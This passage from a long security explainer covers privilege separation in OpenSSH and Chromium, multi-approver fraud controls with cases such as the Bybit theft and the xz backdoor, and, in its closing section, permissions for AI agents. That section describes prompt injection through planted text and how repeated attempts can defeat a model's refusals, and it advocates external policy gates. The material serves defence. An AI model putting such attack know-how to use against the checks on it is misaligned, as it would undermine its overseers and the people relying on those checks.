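It also warns that violations can span several systems. Bob might place orders in the purchasing software under one username and release payments on the bank's website under another. Each system would pass every check described here, because neither contains all four permissions. To find the violation, the company has to combine the permission lists from both systems and match each account to a person before it runs the check.

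## How is a program split so that one compromised part cannot take over the rest?

The office manager who bought monitors that didn't exist could steal because one person held every permission needed for the purchase. Programs can have the same weakness. If the payments service runs as a single program, a bug in the code that reads uploaded files can give an attacker access to everything the program can reach, including the customer records and the key that signs payments. Privilege separation splits the program into parts with different permissions, so an attacker who takes over one part gets access only to what that part can reach.

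The usual design puts the code that handles untrusted input in its own process, a running program whose memory the operating system keeps apart from that of other programs. This process has almost no permissions. When it needs to do something it lacks permission for, it sends a request to a small privileged process, often called a monitor. The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request and checks whether each one makes sense at that stage. For example, a request to open a session before anyone has logged in suggests that an attacker has taken over the unprivileged process.

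The requests that the monitor accepts also need to be narrow. If the monitor handed over a secret key, a compromised process could copy it and use it elsewhere. Instead, the monitor can keep the key and offer to sign one particular message.

### OpenSSH, from connection to login

OpenSSH lets people log in to remote computers. Its server accepts data from strangers, but it needs superuser permissions, which give full control of the machine, to check passwords and start sessions for any user. The original server did both jobs in one process per connection, so a bug could give a stranger that control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman describe how they split the server.

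For each connection, the server starts a monitor, which keeps the superuser permissions, and a worker, which handles all the network traffic. Before the worker reads any data, it switches to an otherwise unused user ID and confines itself to an empty directory, where it can't create files. The monitor then accepts different requests at each stage:

| Stage | What the worker may ask the monitor to do |
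|---|---|
| Connection opens | Supply the numbers for setting up encryption (once), and sign the result to prove the server's identity (once) |
| Encryption is working | Check whether a user name is valid |
| Monitor has checked the user name | Check a password, a key or another proof of identity |
| User has logged in | Open or close a terminal, and help renew the encryption keys |

If the worker sends a request that the current stage doesn't allow, the monitor shuts down. An attacker who takes over the worker before login can therefore submit password guesses, as any stranger can, but can't ask for a terminal.

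After a successful login, the worker needs the user's permissions, but Unix systems generally let only a superuser process switch to another user. The worker therefore passes its encryption keys and other working data to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new worker with that user's permissions. If the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes it to the worker, which never gains permission to open terminals itself.

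An ordinary sandbox around the whole server could not make these distinctions, because its rules don't depend on whether anyone has logged in. From the start, it would have to permit everything a logged-in user might need.

After the split, 67.7% of the code (17,589 of about 26,000 lines, including outside libraries) ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues estimate from this that two thirds of programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra permissions. The estimate assumes errors are spread evenly through the code, and it may be too low because code that interprets untrusted data tends to contain more dangerous errors.

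Five earlier flaws in OpenSSH provide better evidence. Each could have given an attacker superuser permissions, and the split would have contained all five. An attacker could exploit three of them without logging in: an arithmetic error in a check on network packets, a bug in the zlib compression library, and a bug in one of the login methods. The other two required a login, and with the split the attacker would have had only the permissions of the account they logged in to. Some of the five were unknown when the programmers made the split, so they can't have designed it around those flaws. The zlib bug was in someone else's code, so nobody could have found it by reviewing OpenSSH's code. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

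### Chromium's two parts

A web browser runs code written by strangers. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes the 2008 design of Chromium, the open-source browser that Google builds Chrome on. Most browsers at the time ran as a single process, so a bug in an image decoder could let a web page read the user's files or install malicious software.

Chromium's renderer turns a web page into an image on the screen by interpreting the page's text, decoding its pictures and running its JavaScript. It does this inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach. The privileged browser process handles files, network connections and saved passwords.

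The designers gave risky work to the renderer even when the browser process needed the result. To display a website's icon, the browser process downloads the image and sends it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a plain grid of pixels. For uploads, the browser process displays the file-selection window and lets the renderer upload only the files the user picks, even if the renderer is compromised.

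Chromium was too new to have its own record of flaws, so Barth and colleagues examined 129 flaws that other companies had fixed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008. They worked out where each would have occurred in Chromium and placed 87 in the renderer. Of the 54 flaws that let attackers run their own code, 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer and 11 in the browser process. They could not classify the other 5. The sandbox would have contained the 38 in the renderer, unless the attacker had another flaw that allowed escape from it.

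More sandboxing would have done little about the 11 flaws in the browser process, which is the privileged part of the browser. Eight of them came from passing badly checked input to the operating system, such as text from a web link in a command that starts another program, and some part of the browser has to make calls to the operating system. The browser process was also large, with about 700,000 lines of code compared with the renderer's million.

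### Keeping websites apart

The 2008 design protected the user's files, but an attacker who took over a renderer could still read the cookies and saved passwords for every website. To prevent this, Google limited each renderer to a single site (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, *Site Isolation*, 2019). If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, the page and the advertisement run in separate processes and the browser combines their images.

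A compromised renderer for the news site might send a message that falsely identifies its source as the user's bank and requests the bank's cookies. The browser process therefore keeps its own record of which site each renderer belongs to and refuses requests that don't match. An uncompromised renderer never sends such a request, so the browser can treat it as a sign of an attack and shut the renderer down.

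Site isolation also helps against Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors predict which instructions they will need next. Spectre can let a web page read other data in its own process even if the browser has no bugs. Google's engineers could not fix the processors, so they moved other sites' data out of the page's process.

Many pages load pictures and scripts from other sites, so some data still has to cross between sites. A filter blocks documents and data files likely to be private, but only when it can confirm their type, which makes it a deny list. Google chose this design because a filter that relied on the stated file type would have blocked 20% of responses, including scripts that websites needed, whereas this one blocks less than 1%.

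In the six months after Google introduced site isolation, it received two reports of flaws that bypassed the separation between sites, compared with nine in the previous six months. Site isolation would have stopped the attacks in those two reports as well. The numbers are small, and researchers may have begun looking for other kinds of flaw. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, site isolation covers all sites on desktop computers, but on Android it covers only the sites users log in to.

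### How many flaws an attacker needs

To control a computer through Chrome, an attacker now usually needs one flaw to take over the renderer and at least one more to escape from it. Security researchers call this a chain. *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Faris, 2026) reports that three Chinese hacking groups used the same chain of two Chrome flaws and one Windows flaw. One group used it on 3 and 4 September 2026, before fixes were available.

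By then, attackers had exploited six previously unknown Chrome flaws that year, according to Underhill (2026) in *Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026*. This is a count of flaws rather than attacks, so it does not measure how often attackers needed to chain several flaws together. Investigators may also find only one of the flaws an attacker used, which would make chains look rarer than they are.

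Building an exploit chain has become much quicker. In August 2026 the security company XBOW used AI to build one in six days from three Chrome flaws, in the JavaScript engine, an image decoder and the crash reporter. Dolan-Gavitt's *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026) estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. Google paid XBOW $250,000 and fixed the flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model has also built five working chains in laboratory tests, against targets including Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux.

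An attack that chains several flaws is still easier to stop, because a vendor can disable it by fixing any one of them. Suppose each flaw has a 10% chance of being fixed in a given month, independently of the others. An attack that needs one flaw has a 90% chance of surviving the month, while an attack that needs three has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The defender's advantage shrinks if the attacker can replace a fixed flaw with another within days.

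### Counting what each part can reach

The owner of a program can compare designs by listing its parts and the assets each one can reach. Suppose the payments service has four parts: a request reader, which interprets everything that arrives from the internet; a login checker; a records handler, which looks up balances and emails statements; and a payment signer. In a single program, each part can reach all four assets in the table. After the split, each has direct access only to what it needs:

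| Compromised part | Password database | Customer records | Payment key | Email account | Assets before the split | Assets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request reader | | | | | 4 | 0 |
| Login checker | Yes | | | | 4 | 1 |
| Records handler | | Yes | | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| Payment signer | | | Yes | | 4 | 1 |

The total falls from 16 to 4. The biggest drop is in the request reader, which is also the part strangers can attack most easily. An attacker who controls it can still see the passwords people type and the balances that pass through it, but can't copy the whole password database.

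The table counts only the resources each part can access directly, not those it can misuse through requests to other parts. Suppose the records handler will email any customer's statement to any address the request reader supplies, and the payment signer will sign any transfer it receives. A compromised request reader can then misuse the customer records, the email account and the payment key, so its real count is three, even though it has direct access to none of them.

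### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that others trick into misusing its own permissions. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the name in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory where it kept usage statistics, and which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging information, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

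The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, when it should have checked whether the user could. With site isolation, the browser process avoids the same mistake by checking which site a renderer belongs to before handing over cookies. In the payments service, the records handler should send statements only to the address on file, and the signer should rely on the login checker, not the request reader, to identify who has approved a transfer.

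A safer interface can make some harmful requests impossible to express. Reis and colleagues suggest giving each renderer a communication channel tied to one site, so that it cannot request another site's data. OpenSSH's monitor similarly passes the worker an open terminal. Because the worker never supplies a file name, it can't make the monitor open the wrong file.

Badly formed requests might also exploit a bug in the monitor itself. Provos and colleagues recommend carefully auditing the monitor's interface, and their monitor strictly checks every request. Browser extensions show how an interface can undermine a good split. Chrome used to let scripts that extensions added to web pages request data from other sites. The browser process could not distinguish those requests from an attacker's, because both came from the same renderer. Google began requiring extensions to send the requests from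 their own process.

### The shared kernel

Processes on a computer normally rely on one kernel, the core of the operating system, to keep them apart, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can reach every part of a split program. The OpenSSH design assumes that the kernel's interface is secure, and the site isolation design does not try to stop attacks on the kernel. A sandbox can reduce the risk by limiting which kernel functions a process may use. The payments company could also run the signer on a separate machine, so that a kernel flaw on the web server would not by itself expose the payment key.

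A compromised OpenSSH worker can do harm without escaping its confinement. It can use up memory and processor time, although the operating system can limit how much. It can also open network connections, which is dangerous if other machines trust any request that comes from the server's address.

### What the split costs

Splitting OpenSSH had no noticeable effect on its speed. Average login time without compression rose from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds, and sending a 10 MB file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. The worker and monitor exchange only short messages, so the split adds little work. The programmers changed about 950 of the existing 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. They also had to tidy up the boundaries between parts of the program, which they say made the code easier to understand and audit.

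Site isolation was far more demanding. Chrome used 9–13% more memory, and pages took up to 2.25% longer to begin showing their content. The slowdown was greater when users went back to a recent page, because the browser often had the page stored and spent much of the wait starting a new process. For the fastest quarter of these page loads, the time rose by 28%, from 177 to 227 milliseconds. About 350 contributors worked on the project over five years, adding or changing about 450,000 lines of code.

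Much of the difference comes from what the engineers had to preserve. OpenSSH already had a clear boundary at login, and its programmers controlled the code on both sides. Chrome's engineers had to keep other people's websites working, and many of the browser's features depended on each page running in a single process. Once pages were split, searching for a word on a page, for example, required collecting results from several processes without revealing one site's text to another.

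Designers sometimes also have to leave gaps for compatibility. In 2008 Chromium ran plug-ins such as Flash outside its sandbox with all the user's permissions, because existing websites depended on them. An attacker who exploited a flaw in a plug-in could bypass the renderer's protections.

### Proving the privileged part correct

Splitting a program also reduces the amount of code that has to be trusted. If the privileged part is small enough, programmers can formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that the code meets a written specification. A program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof.

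The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel designed to isolate the programs running on it from one another. Its original proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). OpenSSH had nearly as many lines of privileged code after its split (8,391), so a similar proof would have been a huge project for a free program.

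Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) forecast that AI would transform these costs. A language model can write nonsense in a proof without doing harm, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which its model Claude wrote in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

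The two projects proved different things, so dividing 20 years by a few weeks would not give a fair measure of progress:

| | seL4 on 64-bit Arm chips | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| What the proofs establish | The kernel follows its specification and keeps programs from changing or learning each other's data without permission | 239 test programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check |
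| Inputs covered | Any behaviour by the programs above the kernel | Any input under 64 MB |
| Conditions | A published list of assumptions | One thread of execution on a RISC-V chip, a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux |

The proofs for the libraries don't cover functions that the 239 tests never call, and they don't show that a library gives correct answers. A login library that accepted every password could pass, because it would never crash. But attackers often use memory errors to take over code that handles untrusted input, so these proofs could protect the part of a split program that strangers reach first. Claude fixed bugs in some of the libraries before proving them safe.

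The seL4 proofs cover the kernel that programs share. In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company that maintains them, completed the proof that seL4 protects confidential data on 64-bit Arm chips (Proofcraft, 2026). Together with earlier proofs, this establishes that an attack on one program can't spread to another through the kernel, provided the proofs' assumptions hold. But few companies could easily move a payments service to seL4, because it is a small kernel that lacks most of what Linux or Windows provides.

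Newer projects are extending the proofs to more widely used chips and to stronger properties. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of a complete Linux program for x86 chips, which are far more common than RISC-V chips. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal protects its users' keys and verifies who they are talking to. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip. The checker can't verify that those 26,000 lines are right, so people have to review them.

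Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to choosing the specification and the assumptions. For OpenSSH's monitor, a specification might require that the private key never reaches the worker and that no terminal opens before a successful login. For the payment signer, a specification might require two approvals for every transfer. If it didn't also require the approvals to come from different people, the checker would accept a signer that let one clerk approve the same transfer twice.

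## When do two approvers protect no better than one?

A second approver adds little protection when one attack can defeat both, even if the payment signer requires two different people. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each approver by bribing them, deceiving them or infecting their computer. If the two risks are independent, meaning that compromising one approver makes compromising the other no more likely, the chance of compromising both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 20 for a single approver.

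Now suppose that a fifth of each approver's risk comes from a cause they share, such as a virus that spreads through the office network. Each approver's 5% then consists of 1% from the shared cause and 4% from separate causes. The attacker can succeed either way:

```
shared cause:          0.2 × 0.05       = 0.01
two separate attacks:  (0.8 × 0.05)²    = 0.0016
total:                 0.01 + 0.0016    = 0.0116
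```

The total very slightly overstates the risk because it double-counts the rare case in which both events happen. The total is more than four times the figure for independent approvers, even though each approver is as trustworthy as before.

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for one event that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. The calculation above uses their beta-factor model, which the safety standard IEC 61508 suggests for backup equipment. If *p* is the chance that one component fails and β is the share of that chance due to common causes, the chance that two such components both fail is about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

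In this model, halving the shared portion from 20% to 10% would reduce the risk more than adding approvers. With only two approvers, it would cut the risk from 0.0116 to 0.0070. Adding a third compulsory approver instead would cut it to 0.0101, and no number of further approvers could bring it below 0.01. Few companies see enough frauds to measure their own β, but they can look for its causes.

### Two of two, two of three

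Requiring both approvers also delays legitimate work. If each is independently absent 10% of the time, at least one is absent 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. Many organisations therefore appoint a third approver and accept approval from any two of the three.

Under that rule, the attacker needs to compromise at least two of the three people. The chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%. Absences block the work only when at least two people are away, which has a 2.8% chance by the same formula with 10% in place of 5%.

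| Rule | Risk if approvers are independent | Risk if a fifth of it is shared | Honest work blocked by absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.0025 | 0.0116 | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.00725 | 0.0147 | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.0012 | 0.0106 | 0.9% |

With independent approvers, adding a spare nearly triples the risk, because the attacker has three pairs to choose from. With the shared cause, a spare raises the risk by only about a quarter, so a company that already has this weakness loses relatively little security by appointing one. Absences can also have a shared cause, such as a public holiday, when all three approvers may be away and the 2.8% no longer applies.

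### Signing with split keys

A computer can enforce such a rule with digital signatures. In *k*-of-*n* signing, *n* people hold keys, and a transaction is valid only if at least *k* of them take part. In the simplest version, each person has their own complete key. The system that holds the money keeps a list of the *n* keys and counts valid signatures from different keys on that list.

Another version splits a single key among several holders. Suppose the key is 7. A dealer picks the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which equals 7 at *x* = 0, and gives three holders one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can combine their points to work out the line and find the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any value at *x* = 0. To require three holders, the dealer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems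 use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, following a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

If the holders combine their shares on one computer to rebuild the key, whoever controls that computer can copy it. Threshold signing avoids this by letting each holder compute part of a signature without revealing their share.

In both versions, the signatures cover the exact contents of the transaction, so changing the amount afterwards makes them invalid. The check can confirm that three keys signed the same instruction, but not that three people knew what it would do.

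### Three signers and one web page

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. The money was in a cold wallet, a store meant to be hard to reach from the internet, and moving it took at least three signatures. The signers viewed and approved each transaction on a web page run by a supplier, Safe.

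Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the attack from the altered code on that page:

1. The code checked whether someone was about to approve a transaction from Bybit's wallet. For everyone else, the page worked normally.
2. It saved the details of the transfer that the signer intended to approve and put a different instruction in its place.
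3. It sent the replacement to the signer's own wallet device or program for a signature.
4. It then restored the original details beside the new signature, so the remaining signers probably saw an ordinary transfer on the page.

The replacement made Bybit's wallet run a short program that looked like a transfer of zero tokens but changed the record that set which code the wallet ran. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, and they could empty it without further approval from Bybit's signers. The signatures were genuine, so the count of approvals worked as designed.

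The shared weakness began outside Bybit. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that, according to Safe, the attackers broke into one developer's laptop on 4 February and stole login tokens that let them bypass the second login step. The security firm Sygnia found the malicious code on every computer Bybit had used to sign the transaction, but found no break-in to Bybit's own systems. The attackers put clean code back two minutes after the transaction, according to Sygnia's interim findings, quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

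Each signer had a second source of information, the small screen on their hardware wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said he had not checked the transaction on that screen, according to the security company CertiK. A signer who did check could still have missed the change. Rivas and colleagues show that both versions of the transaction would have appeared mostly as long strings of characters, and that Bybit had knowingly approved a transaction of the same unusual type on 14 January.

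More signers looking at the same page would not have helped much. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that makes only ordinary transfers, so it can describe them in readable terms. They also suggest a separate service that checks each transaction against a written policy. Either could have stopped this theft, provided the attackers could not alter the policy through the same page.

### Auditors who relied on the thief's papers

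As comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, Rita Crundwell was in charge of the city's accounts. She stole $53.7 million over two decades. According to *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, which draws on her guilty plea and sentencing documents, she opened a bank account in the city's name in December 1990. She alone controlled it, and the mayor didn't know it existed.

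On 8 September 2009, for example, Crundwell wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 from two city accounts and deposited them in a third. She then wrote a cheque for $350,000 from that account to "Treasurer", deposited it in the secret account, and created an invoice for a sewer project that the state had supposedly completed. The same day she moved $225,000 to her horse business to cover the purchase of a horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

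Crundwell made 159 such invoices to show the auditors. In Dixon, one person paid and others checked, but the checkers were reading evidence that the payer had written. A call to the state about a single large invoice might have exposed her. Shaw Local (2013) reports that, according to court documents, the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen knew of the secret account by 2010 and did not investigate it. The ABA Journal's *Bank and accountants to pay $40M settlement in city embezzlement case* reports that the firm later agreed to pay about $36 million of a $40 million settlement with the city.

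An employee standing in for Crundwell during an extended absence in 2011 discovered the theft. The employee asked for all the city's bank statements, found the account and told the mayor, who reported Crundwell to law enforcement that autumn. She was arrested in April 2012. During earlier absences, Crundwell had arranged for a relative or colleagues to collect the post and set her letters aside. Compulsory holidays therefore work only if the replacement does the whole job and gets records directly from the bank.

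### A release that nobody else built

Many Linux systems include xz, a set of compression tools that an unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) shows that other people, who were probably invented, then complained by email that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. Collin replied that xz was a hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release.

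The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. In February 2024, Tan hid malicious code in files that appeared to be test data. The next day, Tan published a release containing a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands through OpenSSH on some Linux systems without logging in.

A second reviewer might not have found the XZ Utils backdoor, because reviewers normally read the public source code and part of the attack was a script included only in the release packages. Lasse Collin, the project's maintainer, confirmed that the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the public source and that Jia Tan had created and signed the bad packages. Reviewers could have caught the difference by building the package from the public source and comparing it with the released one.

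An honest reviewer had also accepted part of Tan's preparations. In June 2023 "Hans Jansen", probably another invented identity, proposed a change that made one function faster but also provided a hook for the later attack. Collin reworked part of the change and accepted it because it looked like a reasonable improvement by itself. If xz had required approval from two contributors, the attacker could have tried to supply both. Requiring approval from two accounts adds little protection unless the project knows that different people control them.

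In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the programmer Andres Freund (2024) describes finding the attack by accident. Logins were using too much processor time, and in one test a refused login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. Freund's evidence came from measuring the finished program, and Tan could not directly alter those measurements by controlling the project. By then the backdoored versions had spread mostly to test versions of Linux systems.

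### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

In those three cases, the approvers or checkers relied on a page, an invoice or a package that someone else controlled. People can also make the same mistake without relying on a shared source. Two computer scientists tested this on programmers in 1984 and published the full results in 1986.

In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method assumes that faults in different versions are unrelated, so that two versions will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

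Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The set was different for each program so that shared tests would not filter out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

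Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the rates in the paper, that would have happened on about 127 cases. A standard statistical test gave a score of 100.51, and a score above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

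The shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Using programmers from two universities didn't help, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed each affected programs from both.

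The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that we can't assume people working separately will make independent errors. The question has become practical again because, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models have made it easy to write many versions. Models may share errors, just as the students did.

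### Finding what the approvers share

Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers do not rely on chance to make their backups different. They look for ways in which all the parts could fail together and change the design to remove them. The payments service can do the same by listing what its clerk and supervisor both depend on:

| Shared dependency | How it could defeat both | A way to separate them |
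|---|---|---|
| Approval page | An altered page shows both the same false recipient | The supervisor reads the recipient on a separate device that receives the details from the bank |
| Supplier's invoice | Both trust forged bank details | The supervisor calls the supplier on a number already on file |
| IT administrator | One person can reset both logins | Each approver has a physical login key, and a reset needs a second administrator |
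| Manager | The same person can pressure both | The supervisor reports to another department |

Separating the approvers takes time, so a company might use all four measures for a new supplier or a large transfer and only the separate device for a monthly rent payment.

### Collusion and random choice

Approvers are also no longer independent if they plan the fraud together. An employee who wants to steal can spend months looking for a willing colleague, then send every false transfer to that colleague for approval.

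Clark and Wilson proposed choosing the participants at random, so that conspirators can't count on working together. Suppose a clerk has one accomplice among ten possible approvers. If the clerk chooses the approver, the accomplice gets every false transfer. If the software chooses at random each time, the accomplice has a 1 in 10 chance of getting a given false transfer and a 1 in 100 chance of getting both of two. Whenever the software picks someone else, the clerk risks discovery.

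The clerk must not be able to get a new randomly chosen approver by cancelling a transfer and resubmitting it. If the accomplice has a 10% chance of being chosen each time, the chance that the accomplice is chosen at least once in ten submissions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The software should therefore keep the original approver when a clerk resubmits a transfer, and report repeated cancellations. It should also prevent approvers from passing requests to a colleague of their choice.

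Choosing the approver at random works poorly in a small group. If there are only two possible approvers and one is an accomplice, the accomplice gets about half the transfers. Random choice also doesn't help when approvers rely on a shared display, because even a group of ten may all be looking at the same false page.

### Approval without reading

If one of two approvers clicks "approve" on everything without reading it, the company's records show two approvals, but at most one person has checked the request. This can happen without dishonesty. If 499 of the last 500 transfers were correct, reading the next one seems like a waste of time, and each approver may assume that the other has read it. People who approve an AI agent's actions all day face the same temptation.

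Suppose each of three signers reads 20% of transactions, at random and independently. The chance that at least one reads a given transaction is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But if all three read only the transactions that look unusual, none of them will read a fraudulent one that looks routine. The Bybit attackers disguised their instruction as a routine internal transfer.

A company can measure how well its approvers check requests by planting false ones, provided these can't move real money. If an approver receives 20 in a year and stops 5, the company knows that the approval step catches about a quarter of obvious errors. It can also require approvers to read the details, for example by having them type the last four digits of the recipient's account from a separately obtained document. Asking for fewer approvals leaves more time to read each request, which is a good reason to let small payments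 to known suppliers go through with a single approval.

### Administrators and emergencies

Two approvers may protect no better than one if one person can change the approval rule. An administrator of the payments service could reduce the required approvals from two to one or add a friend to the list of approvers. A change to the rule should therefore need at least as many approvals as the transfers it governs. It should also take effect after a delay, perhaps a day, with a notice to every approver. Adding an approver, replacing a lost key and updating the approval software all count as changes to the rule.

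Suppliers may have the same power. Safe said the developer whose laptop the attackers compromised was one of very few staff with higher access. Bybit could require three of its own employees to sign, but it could not control how many people at Safe had to approve a change to the page those employees relied on.

Emergency access can also remove the protection of a second approver. Suppose any of five managers can release a transfer alone in an emergency, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one independently. The attacker then has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of compromising at least one manager, and can use that manager's access to declare a false emergency and release the transfer. If the transfer always required two independent approvers, the chance of compromising both would be 0.25%.

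This is another reason to leave payments off the list of emergency actions. If the company must be able to pay someone during an outage, it can prepare a short list of recipients beforehand, with a payment limit for each. Someone who did not use the emergency access should review every use the next day.

### What a small team can do

A business with two employees can't choose approvers at random or keep ordering, delivery and payment in separate departments, but it can bring in someone from outside. An accountant could approve transfers above a set amount, or the bank could require a second approval from the owner's phone. The owner should see the payment details in the bank's own app instead of in a message from the bookkeeper.

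Where a second approval for every payment is too slow, later checks can provide some of the protection. The bank can send statements directly to someone who can't make payments. Each month, that person can confirm a few transactions with the suppliers, using contact details that the bookkeeper didn't provide. The two employees can also swap jobs for two weeks a year, including handling each other's post and email. These checks may come too late to recover money already lost, but Dixon lost an average of more than $2.5 million a year for two decades, so even a yearly check would have saved most of it.

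A programmer who maintains a project alone can have a public build service produce each release from the public source code. Users can then repeat the build and compare their result with the release. A maintainer of another project might agree to sign releases after making that comparison, which takes much less time than reviewing all the code.

A delay can help when nobody else is available to approve. The bank might wait two days before allowing payments to a new recipient and alert the owner each day. If the owner has an 80% chance of noticing each alert, the chance of noticing at least one of the two is 96%, assuming the chances are independent. An owner who is on a flight or in hospital may miss both, so a second person should receive the alerts too.

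## What should an AI agent be allowed to do by default, and how should it stop?

A bank can delay payments to new recipients because it knows in advance which action to delay, but the owner of an AI agent often doesn't. Suppose the payments service uses an agent to answer customers. To settle one complaint, the agent might search old emails, query the database, write a short program to compare two lists of payments, and issue a refund. Nobody chose that sequence beforehand, and the next complaint may need a different one.

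### What differs from ordinary software

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines how long-standing security principles apply to agents. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. For an agent, the only basis for deciding which permissions it needs is the user's request.

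Their example is a programmer who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a website where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. Software could work out the new permissions from the new request, but by then the agent has read the issue, and a stranger may have written part of it to influence which permissions the software grants. Erasing what the agent has read removes this danger, but also removes information the agent may need.

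In a prompt injection attack, an attacker redirects an agent by planting text in material it reads, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. A designer can't forbid agents to act on anything they read, because the manual for a tool has to affect how the agent uses it. Web browsers have a similar problem when a page loads code from another site, but a browser can restrict each script according to the address it came from. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no equally reliable record of where an instruction came from.

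It is also less obvious where to put the check. For an agent that operates a web browser by clicking and typing, a rule about clicks at certain screen positions would be useless. The message the browser then sends to the website is easier to judge, because it shows whether the click posts a comment or deletes a project.

The language model is a poor place to check whether an action is allowed. If a model refuses a forbidden action 99% of the time, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A safer design puts the check in a policy gate, which is software outside the model that permits or refuses each action the agent proposes. An attacker who deceives the model then gains no permission that the agent didn't already have.

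### What six government agencies recommend

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) sets out advice from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. A company that lets a coding agent change its main product goes beyond that advice.

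Several of their recommendations apply the older rules to agents:

| Recommendation | How the payments service might apply it |
|---|---|
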